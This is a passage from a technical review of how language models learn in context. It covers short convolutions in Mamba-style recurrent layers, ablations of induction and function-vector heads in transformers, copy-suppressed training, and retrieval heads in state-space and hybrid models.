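For recurrent models, the part that matters most in these experiments is often the short convolution. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained models on sequences of zeros and ones from random Markov chains. In a first-order chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence has new probabilities, and the model has to estimate them from the symbols so far. The best estimate that the next symbol is $j$ is

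$$\frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta},$$

where $n$ counts how often the current symbol has already been followed by another, $n_j$ counts how often that other symbol was $j$, and $\beta$ depends on how the chains were drawn. In the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0, the current symbol is 0, and both earlier zeros were followed by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate for 1 is therefore $3/4$.

A one-layer Mamba-2 model learned this rule almost exactly. It failed without its convolution, even when Bondaschi and colleagues increased the model's width from 10 to 1,000. A much simpler version did as well as the full model. It kept the convolution and the recurrence but had no output gate, feed-forward layer or nonlinear functions in its inputs. To count each time 0 is followed by 1, the layer needs both symbols at once, and the convolution provides them. If the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, the convolution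 has to cover at least $k+1$ tokens.

But an additional layer can replace the convolution. Mamba-2 without the convolution solved the task with two layers. A transformer also needed two layers, but only one when Bondaschi and colleagues added a convolution to its queries, keys and values. Mamba-3 instead replaces the convolution with an extra term in its recurrence.

The results on text fit this explanation. The table shows perplexity for Mamba-2 on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and books (PG-19), where lower is better:

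| Text and size of model | Full model | Without convolution | Without gating factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 14.5 million parameters | 27.55 | 30.68 | 32.16 |
| Wikipedia, 12 layers, 110 million | 21.38 | 21.46 | 21.71 |
| Books, 12 layers, 200 million | 14.16 | 14.28 | 14.66 |

Removing the convolution raised perplexity by 11 percent in the small model but by less than 1 percent in the 12-layer models. Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that other layers compensate for the missing convolution. The 12-layer models are larger as well as deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Perplexity also measures much more than learning from the prompt.

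The gating factor mattered more than the convolution on text, but it had no role on ordinary Markov chains, where the trained model kept it close to 1 so its state did not decay. When Bondaschi and colleagues added a special token after which the probabilities changed, the model learned to set the factor to 0 at that token and restart its count. Decay is useful when old evidence stops being valid, so it will look unnecessary on a task where that never happens.

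### Convolution, decay and write rules at a fixed state size

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested several parts separately on associative recall with 32 pairs. All their models had one layer, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. The convolution covers four tokens and adds nothing to the recurrent state. Average accuracy, over ten or more runs each, was as follows:

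| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule with decay | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without its removal term | 0.390 | 0.958 |

A model that ignored the keys and guessed among the values in the prompt would score about 0.07. The convolution helped every type of layer. RWKV-7, a recent recurrent design, has a term that removes old content from the state before writing new content, much like the delta rule. This term adds 0.26 to accuracy without the convolution but only 0.03 with it. An experimenter who compared a delta-rule layer without a convolution to a complete Mamba-2 layer could easily attribute the effect of the convolution to the recurrence.

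But part of the effect comes from the learning rate. According to Boesch and Wee, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) showed that a well-chosen learning rate can restore much of Mamba's recall without a convolution. Boesch and Wee tried three rates. At the best one, the delta-rule layer reached 0.870 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, so the gain from the convolution fell from 0.47 to 0.13. Mamba-2 without the convolution never got above 0.172. This result doesn't refute the earlier study, because Boesch and Wee used their own simplified implementation of Mamba-2, which learns less well than the official one.

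Decay made no measurable difference to recall. After three runs, it seemed to lower the delta-rule layer's accuracy by 0.32, but after twenty, average accuracy was 0.561 without decay and 0.518 with it, a difference well within chance. Accuracy in individual runs without decay ranged from 0.09 to 0.93. Many ablation studies use only a few runs, and with this much variation they could show an effect that doesn't exist.

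Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, reduced a one-layer Mamba to a convolution followed by linear attention. They removed the decay, output gate, normalisation, nonlinear functions and residual connections, and the model could still perform recall. They prove that the number of entries in its state must grow at the same rate as the number of bits in the counting argument.

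Arda and colleagues, by contrast, found that Mamba-2 failed at their content-routing task without a sharp nonlinearity. The results probably differ because Koren and colleagues use symbols whose learned embeddings hardly overlap. The keys in content routing do overlap, so the model needs another way to suppress the wrong ones.

A layer with all of these parts can still fail because of how it was trained. Boesch and Wee placed irrelevant tokens between four pairs and the query. The recurrent models, now with two layers, scored at chance at every prompt length, including a model that had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly in the earlier task. Attention scored 100 percent. Varying the distance between the pairs and the query during training solved the problem in 7 of 10 runs, with no change to the model. On a harder version in which the irrelevant tokens reused the same keys, a similar training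 schedule worked in 9 of 10 runs with the convolution and in none of 10 without it.

All of these recall experiments train the model on the task itself. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares this with ordinary language-model training. Linear attention models learned substantial recall when trained directly on the task, and the number of pairs they could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to the size of their state. Training on text did not reliably produce the same ability.

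## Disabling attention heads in trained transformers

Most experiments that disable parts of a trained transformer focus on two types of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads. Researchers disagree about which type in-context learning depends on.

### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Suppose a text mentions "the Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "the", "D", "urs" and "leys", and later reaches "the D urs" again. Two heads in different layers can predict that "leys" comes next.

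They work like the pair of heads that solves associative recall. The first, a previous-token head, records at the earlier "leys" that the previous token was "urs". In a later layer, the induction head compares the current "urs" with these records and attends to the earlier "leys", a step Olsson and colleagues call prefix matching. Its value and output matrices then raise the score of "leys" as the next token. Once "leys" is in the text, it becomes the next query, so the two heads can repeat a whole passage.

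The procedure works even for tokens that never occurred together in training, so researchers find induction heads by giving the model a random sequence twice in a row. A head's induction score is the share of its attention during the second copy that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the circuit, which also takes two layers. The earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The later head moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

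### Why one layer is not enough

In a single ordinary attention layer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position. The key for "leys" doesn't include the fact that "urs" came before it, so the head can't match on the preceding token. The layer could still succeed by encoding the whole prompt in its output vector and having a later feed-forward layer work out the answer, but only if the vector is large enough.

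Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn this into a proof. Their prompt has the form

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \,?$$

where each $f_i$ is a random bit. One of the $e_i$ is a question mark and the rest are zeros. The last token is also a question mark, so the right answer is the bit that followed the earlier one. In one layer, the keys and values of the bits are the same wherever that earlier question mark is. All $k$ bits together affect a head's output only through a weighted average of their values and the total weight they receive, which amounts to $m+1$ numbers for vectors of length $m$. These numbers have to be enough to recover any of the bits, because the question mark could be anywhere. With $h$ heads and $p$ bits of precision, it follows that

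$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C}$$

for some constant $C$. The required size grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

The bound is loose for models of ordinary size. A layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, so the theorem rules out success only on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens. One-layer models fail on much shorter prompts, probably because training doesn't find the roundabout solution. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky note that Bietti and colleagues had trouble training one-layer transformers on this task but could train two-layer ones.

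*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one attention head each, and no feed-forward layers, are enough for a circuit that matches one preceding symbol. The first layer can work from positions alone and the second from content alone. Earlier constructions with one head per layer used three layers to match several preceding symbols, but *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for matches of any length.

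### The case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning (ICL) in transformers of all sizes. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and measured ICL by token-loss difference.

In every model with more than one layer, this measure jumped early in training, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. The jump took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same window in which induction heads formed. Predictions changed in the way the circuit would suggest. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the "leys" in repeated mentions of the Dursleys, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

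This part of the evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may learn at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. They also had only about 15 snapshots of training for the large models, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence for those models.

They then changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

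$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ maps it into the range from 0 to 1. The key at "leys" now contains some of "urs" without any help from an earlier layer. If ICL depends on induction, a one-layer model should now show the jump, and it did. In two-layer models the jump came earlier than before. The change amounts to a two-token convolution on the keys, and it saves a layer here just as convolutions did in the Markov-chain experiments.

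The third piece of evidence came from ablations. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in models with up to six layers, more than 50,000 ablations in all when repeated across training snapshots. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Small models with feed-forward layers gave similar results, but there the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret, because ICL could come from attention and feed-forward layers working together. The full-size models had no ablations at all. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

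| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to ICL | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also gave examples of induction heads in large models that do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words in a translated sentence. Another worked on lists with lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads could plausibly help with few-shot tasks, but a few examples can't establish how much of a large model's ICL comes from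 them.

One of their own results suggests that token-loss difference doesn't fully capture few-shot ability. After the jump, the difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one, although few-shot ability generally improves a great deal with size. The large model's advantage in loss arose mostly within the first ten tokens of a text, before the 50th token, where the measure starts.

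Later tests on small models have given mixed support. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a task that induction solves. Removing the first layer's heads' direct effect on the output, while keeping their contribution to the second layer, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 percent, so the second layer's heads were producing the answers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the single strongest induction head in small pretrained models. This clearly impaired copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but in the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or indistinguishable from that of disabling a random head. Disabling the feed-forward layer next to the head did at least as much damage. That comparison doesn't establish which matters more for copying, because a feed-forward layer is much larger than one head and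 the study used zero ablation.

### How researchers find function-vector heads

A model can't complete a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by copying, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. It has to infer that the task is to name capitals, then apply that to a new country. Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, found that transformers form a compact representation of the task, which Todd's group named a function vector. Some attention heads write this representation into the residual stream.

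To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt use a method from Todd and colleagues. They first run the model on many correct prompts for one task $t$ and average the output of a head $a$, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$. The countries and answers differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly retains what the prompts have in common. They then shuffle the answers within each prompt, for example to "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The model can no longer infer the task reliably. Finally, they run the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ again with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ recovers:

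$$S(a) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big).$$

A function-vector head is one with a high average score across many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt checked the method by summing the average outputs of the top 2 percent of heads and inserting the sum into the residual stream a third of the way through the model. This brought accuracy on shuffled prompts close to its normal level in most of their models, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

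### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They ranked every head once by induction score and once by function-vector score, then ablated the top 1 to 20 percent of heads in each ranking. They ran the few-shot tests on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads.

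Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers. But the scores are related, since a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

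Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and removing either kind lowered it more than removing random heads. These results do not correct for overlap between the function-vector and induction sets. As more heads were removed, the difference between the two effects shrank, partly because the sets increasingly contained the same heads.

The exclusion control separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating one kind while sparing the top 2 percent of the other. With this control, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally. Zero ablation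 and replacement with another head's output led to the same conclusion as mean ablation.

The results changed when the measure was token-loss difference. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. From about 345 million parameters upwards, removing induction heads lowered the measure more than removing function-vector heads, although this gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure, and some from their use of small models for ablations.

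The way Yin and Steinhardt select heads favours function-vector heads in this comparison. They choose function-vector heads by their causal effect on few-shot answers, but choose induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. A head chosen because it improves few-shot answers will probably matter for few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't make the two selection methods equivalent.

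In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

They suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that makes the more complex one easier to learn. Few-shot accuracy did start to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores rose sharply. Another possibility is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy, which is hard to explain if induction is essential to how these heads work.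 Some function-vector heads also never had high induction scores, so the first explanation can't cover all of them.

### Evidence that induction heads do matter for few-shot tasks

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion with larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They tested few-shot accuracy directly. In their letter tasks, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" if it follows a certain pattern and "Bar" if it is random. In their word tasks, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels are meaningless, so the model has to learn from the examples when each one applies.

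The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B, with 10 examples for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task. The random heads come from the same layers as the induction heads.

| Task | Full model | 1% of heads removed: induction | 1%: random | 3%: induction | 3%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursive letters | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
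| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

The effect on the letter tasks is very large for so few heads, since one percent of this model's heads is about ten. In InternLM2-20B, the losses were usually smaller but followed the same pattern.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, so that a token couldn't attend to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. On a task with repeated letters, blocking the pattern in 3 percent of heads lowered Llama's accuracy to 58.7 percent. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern generally hurt performance more than removing the heads.

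On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 percent of Llama's heads cut this improvement by 63.8 percent if those heads were induction heads and by 11.8 percent if they were random. Hate-speech detection was an exception and showed no such gap. In most tasks, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more with ten examples than with none, which suggests that the damage was specific to learning from examples.

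Yin and Steinhardt reply that these ablations didn't account for the overlap between the two kinds of head. Their own ablations also made induction heads look important until they spared the strongest function-vector heads, which nearly eliminated the effect. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't repeat the ablations on Crosbie and Shutova's models or tasks. Also, in the seven models where the top 2 percent of each kind don't overlap, sparing function-vector heads makes no difference until more than 2 percent of heads are removed, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found large effects after removing only 1 percent.

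Blocking the attention pattern also doesn't show whether a head copies labels or works out the task. The blocked positions include the labels of earlier examples. A head would have to read those labels to copy one, but it might also need them to work out the task.

The difference between the tasks may matter more. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right answer is always one of a few labels and normally appears in the examples, so a head can solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. Such a head is much less useful for naming a capital that isn't in the examples. Experiments that alter induction during training support this distinction.

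### Suppressing copying during training

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models using a loss that gives little reward for induction. Their method, HAPAX, leaves out the loss at any token that completes a pair already seen in the same text. If "urs leys" has occurred before, for example, predicting "leys" after a later "urs" doesn't count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They compared the resulting 1-billion-parameter model to one trained normally on the same data.

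The HAPAX model was 66 percent less accurate than the normal one at repeating random sequences. Only 1 of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and 6 of its 10 highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. A third model, trained for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5 percent on copying, compared with 93.7 for the normal model and 13.3 for HAPAX. This indicates that HAPAX copied poorly because of which tokens its training ignored rather than how many.

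Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to generate the answer instead of selecting it from the query. Each prompt had five examples. For tasks with few possible answers, the correct answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded examples with that answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Normal training | HAPAX |
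|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, 1 billion parameters | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Same, right answer absent from examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| All 34 tasks, 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| Same, right answer absent from examples | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| Sentiment only, 1 billion parameters | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Same, right answer absent from examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |

Overall, suppressing copying hardly affected ordinary few-shot accuracy. The rows where the right answer is absent from the examples make HAPAX look better than it is. Sentiment has only two labels, so if the right answer is "negative", every example in the prompt is labeled "positive". A model that follows the examples will then be wrong, which gives an advantage to one that copies less. Tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses avoid this problem, because the right answer rarely appears in their examples. On the four tasks about word forms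 and meanings, HAPAX scored 39.8 percent and the normal model 30.3 percent.

HAPAX was usually much worse on tasks that do require selecting an item from the query, such as picking the first of three words. Its low score on ordinary sentiment prompts is consistent with this. Few-shot classification can depend heavily on copying labels even when few-shot translation or grammar does not. Crosbie and Shutova tested classification, so their result and Yin and Steinhardt's could both be right for the tasks they used.

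Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX and were still important for tasks that require new answers. Few-shot ability appeared at about the same time as in the normal model. These results weaken the idea that a model must suddenly form many induction heads before it gains few-shot ability. They don't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, since some induction remained.

Previous-token heads may affect more of a model's behavior than the induction heads they feed. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models' accuracy declined more gradually. Information about the preceding token has many uses, such as assembling words from their pieces, so the damage may not be specific to ICL.

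Token-loss difference behaved differently from accuracy. Under HAPAX it never made its usual jump, and it got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues computed it using only tokens that induction can't predict, the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The standard measure therefore mostly reflects copying, which explains why removing induction heads affects it so strongly.

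Both models performed modestly, with average accuracy around 20 percent and scores close to zero on some translation tasks. The main comparison used one run of each model, although two more pairs of runs on different hardware followed the same trends. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored near-repetitions, reduced copying by 89 percent but cut accuracy on the 34 tasks to 10.9 percent. It ignored more than half of the training tokens, so it may have removed much useful training signal along with the reward for copying.

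Before settling on this method, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual place. When they reset the weights of each head that became an induction head, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times the normal number of induction heads. The models still learned to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. They also cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much each training token counted.

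### Adding copying to the training data

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse and gave models extra training in copying. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first a snippet preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for every model of a given size.

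In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot accuracy didn't consistently improve. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were nearly the same with and without snippets. The averages were only 22 to 24 percent at every size, so the benchmarks may have been too hard to reveal a difference. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best without snippets. The snippets also replaced ordinary text, and all the models trained with them had higher perplexity on ordinary text (14.9 against 14.1 at the largest size). Any benefit from the snippets would have had to make up for that loss.

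Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks:

| Parameters (billions) | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
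| 0.5 | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on ordinary text relied more on their top induction heads than the models trained with the snippets did, although the snippets were designed to strengthen those heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the snippets creates several heads that can replace one another. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on a head with a high induction score.

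The rise of 17 percent after removing random heads suggests that the results are noisy, at least in the smallest model. The study also lacks the exclusion control, so some of the damage could come from removing heads that carry function vectors. Several of the 19 tasks require the model to choose an item from the prompt, and HAPAX models also performed poorly on tasks of this kind.

### Heads in one architecture and another

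All of these ablations used transformers with softmax attention, so they can't show that other architectures need the same heads. Even the small change in the smeared-key models made the previous-token head unnecessary. Purely recurrent models have no key-value cache for an induction head to search.

A function vector is even less tied to attention, because it is a vector in the residual stream, and many recurrent models have a residual stream too. Testing whether they use it to encode the task requires interventions on those models.

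## Interventions on trained state-space and hybrid models

A state-space layer updates a state after every token and has no attention pattern to inspect. But the update is linear, so the layer's output at each token is still a weighted sum over all the tokens so far. Researchers can compute these weights and disable parts of the layer, as they do with attention heads.

### Writing a recurrent layer as a matrix

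Under Mamba-2's rule, $h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t$ and $y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$, the output at the third token is

$$y_3 = \gamma_3\,(C_3\cdot B_3)\,x_3 + \alpha_3\gamma_2\,(C_3\cdot B_2)\,x_2 + \alpha_3\alpha_2\gamma_1\,(C_3\cdot B_1)\,x_1 .$$

In general, token $t$ gives an earlier token $s$ the weight

$$M_{ts} = (\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{s+1})\;\gamma_s\;(C_t\cdot B_s),$$

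and the whole layer computes $Y = MX$. Softmax attention has the same form, with the attention weights $a_{ts}$ as the entries of $M$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived such a matrix for the original Mamba, and Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, did so for SSMs in general.

An SSM's weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. Each weight also includes a decay factor $\alpha$ for every token after the one being read, up to and including the current token. If every $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the other factors are 1, the third token's weights on the three tokens are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. To read only the first token, the layer needs a $C_3$ nearly orthogonal to both $B_2$ and $B_3$.

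Dao and Gu also prove that any block of $M$ on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, the size of the state for one channel (one entry of the token vector). Suppose each of 20 later tokens has to read a different one of 20 earlier tokens and nothing else. The block of $M$ that links these tokens has one nonzero entry in every row and column, so its rank is 20, and the layer needs $N \ge 20$. The exponential in softmax attention removes this limit.

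In Mamba-2, a head is a group of channels, typically 64 or 128, that share one matrix, much as in an attention head. In the original Mamba, each channel has its own matrix and so counts as a head. Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model built on the original Mamba, therefore has 8,192 heads per layer, compared with 32 attention heads per layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How a transformer finds the letter of an answer

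Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, used this matrix view to study why SSMs tend to do badly on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The model has to produce the letter of the right option out of four, which requires both knowledge of the subject and retrieval of the letter from the prompt. For comparison, they used six knowledge benchmarks that score the probability of each answer's full text, which requires much less retrieval.

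Removing layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, steadily lowered knowledge scores, but MMLU accuracy hardly changed until the removal of one particular layer made it collapse. The smallest model that still did well on MMLU had 18 of the original 32 layers, and it depended on one head in each of its last two layers.

The earlier head, called a gather head, condenses a stretch of text into one token. In the line "B. Access Point", it moves information about the letter and the words to the line break at the end. The later head, called an aggregate head, acts at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. It gives the most weight to the line break with the right summary and copies its information. The pair resembles the previous-token head and the induction head, but a gather head can collect a whole phrase instead of a single token.

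The pruned model scored 66.3 percent on MMLU with all the other heads in those two layers removed. Disabling the gather head lowered the MMLU score to 24.4 percent, and disabling the aggregate head lowered it to 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing. The knowledge score stayed near 39 percent in every case.

That stable knowledge score is weaker evidence than it seems. The six benchmarks have two or four options per question, so guessing would average about 33 percent, and a score of 39 has little room to fall. The intact model is a better test because it scores 68.5 percent on knowledge. When Bick and colleagues disabled 20 of its heads, its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1 to 38.1 percent, but its knowledge score fell only to 64.8.

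They also tested ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, in two formats. With 20 heads disabled, accuracy fell from 84.3 to 49.3 percent in a conversational format where the model writes its answer, but only from 54.9 to 47.3 percent when they scored the answer texts. Both formats used the same questions, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the larger drop.

A single head was decisive only in the pruned model, where few other heads could make up for its loss. In the intact model, disabling ten heads lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. On a simpler task, looking up one of 20 entries in a made-up dictionary, the intact model's accuracy was 85.6 percent. It fell to 76 percent without the gather head and 62 percent without the aggregate head.

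### The same two steps in state-space models

Bick and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models without attention, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model that its developers distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, meaning they trained it to imitate that model. The table shows the pruned models' MMLU accuracy in percent. Only the listed heads remain in the last two layers.

| Pruned model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both kinds active | Gather disabled | Aggregate disabled | Both disabled |
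|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Eight of the more than 16,000 channels in those two layers account for Falcon-Mamba's entire margin over guessing. Bick and colleagues also restricted the remaining heads so that gather heads could read only the tokens of their own answer option and aggregate heads could read only the summary tokens. Accuracy did not fall in any of the three models, which is good evidence that the two steps are sufficient.

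Both kinds of head are less clearly necessary in the SSMs than in Llama. Disabling either kind reduced accuracy to near-random levels only in Llama, although Bick and colleagues describe the result without that restriction. The SSMs still scored between 36 and 42 percent with one kind disabled. Some of the information must therefore reach the answer by another route, perhaps because the remaining heads do part of both jobs or because earlier layers have already combined some of the options.

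The SSM heads also have smoother patterns. Their gather heads take in tokens from outside the option, and their aggregate heads put weight on the summary token and also on its neighbours. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state. The limit this state puts on rank can't be the whole explanation, because telling four options apart requires a rank of at most four. Gradual decay and imperfect separation between the vectors $B_s$ seem more likely causes in prompts this short.

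According to Bick and colleagues, SSMs compensate by spreading retrieval over more heads. They ranked the heads of each intact model by how much accuracy on the dictionary task fell without them, and then disabled the highest-ranked ones. The results on MMLU, in percent, were:

| Intact model | No heads disabled | 10 disabled | 20 disabled | 30 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3 | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
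| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Llamba-3B | 52.5 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Zamba2-7B (attention heads only) | 65.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 |

Llamba-8B hardly changed when its top-ranked heads were removed. This may be because many of its heads are redundant, or because the ranking missed the important ones. The published list of its top 50 heads contains none of the three heads that the pruned version needed for MMLU. The smaller Llamba-3B lost almost 10 points when its first ten heads were removed, so SSMs don't all decline gradually.

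### Hybrids leave the selection to attention

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid in which about one layer in seven uses attention and the rest are Mamba-2. Bick and colleagues identified nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and disabled them only at the last token. The heads could still gather information at earlier tokens, but couldn't select from it when the model had to answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, losing three quarters of its margin above guessing, while the knowledge score stayed around 70 percent. The intact Mamba-2 layers did not make up for the disabled heads.

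In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) found that other hybrids also rely on attention for retrieval. They tested Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which alternates recurrent layers with attention over the last 2,048 tokens. The models had to find one sentence in a long irrelevant text. With all attention disabled during generation, accuracy was zero in all three models, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question.

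With only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, Jamba could still find the sentence almost every time, and its MMLU score fell by 6 points. Without any attention, it lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks.

Michalak and Abreu ablated attention in hybrid models and found that the models could no longer retrieve. They concluded that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. But the ablations don't rule out a contribution from the recurrent layers, because the attention layers read from a residual stream that the recurrent layers helped build.

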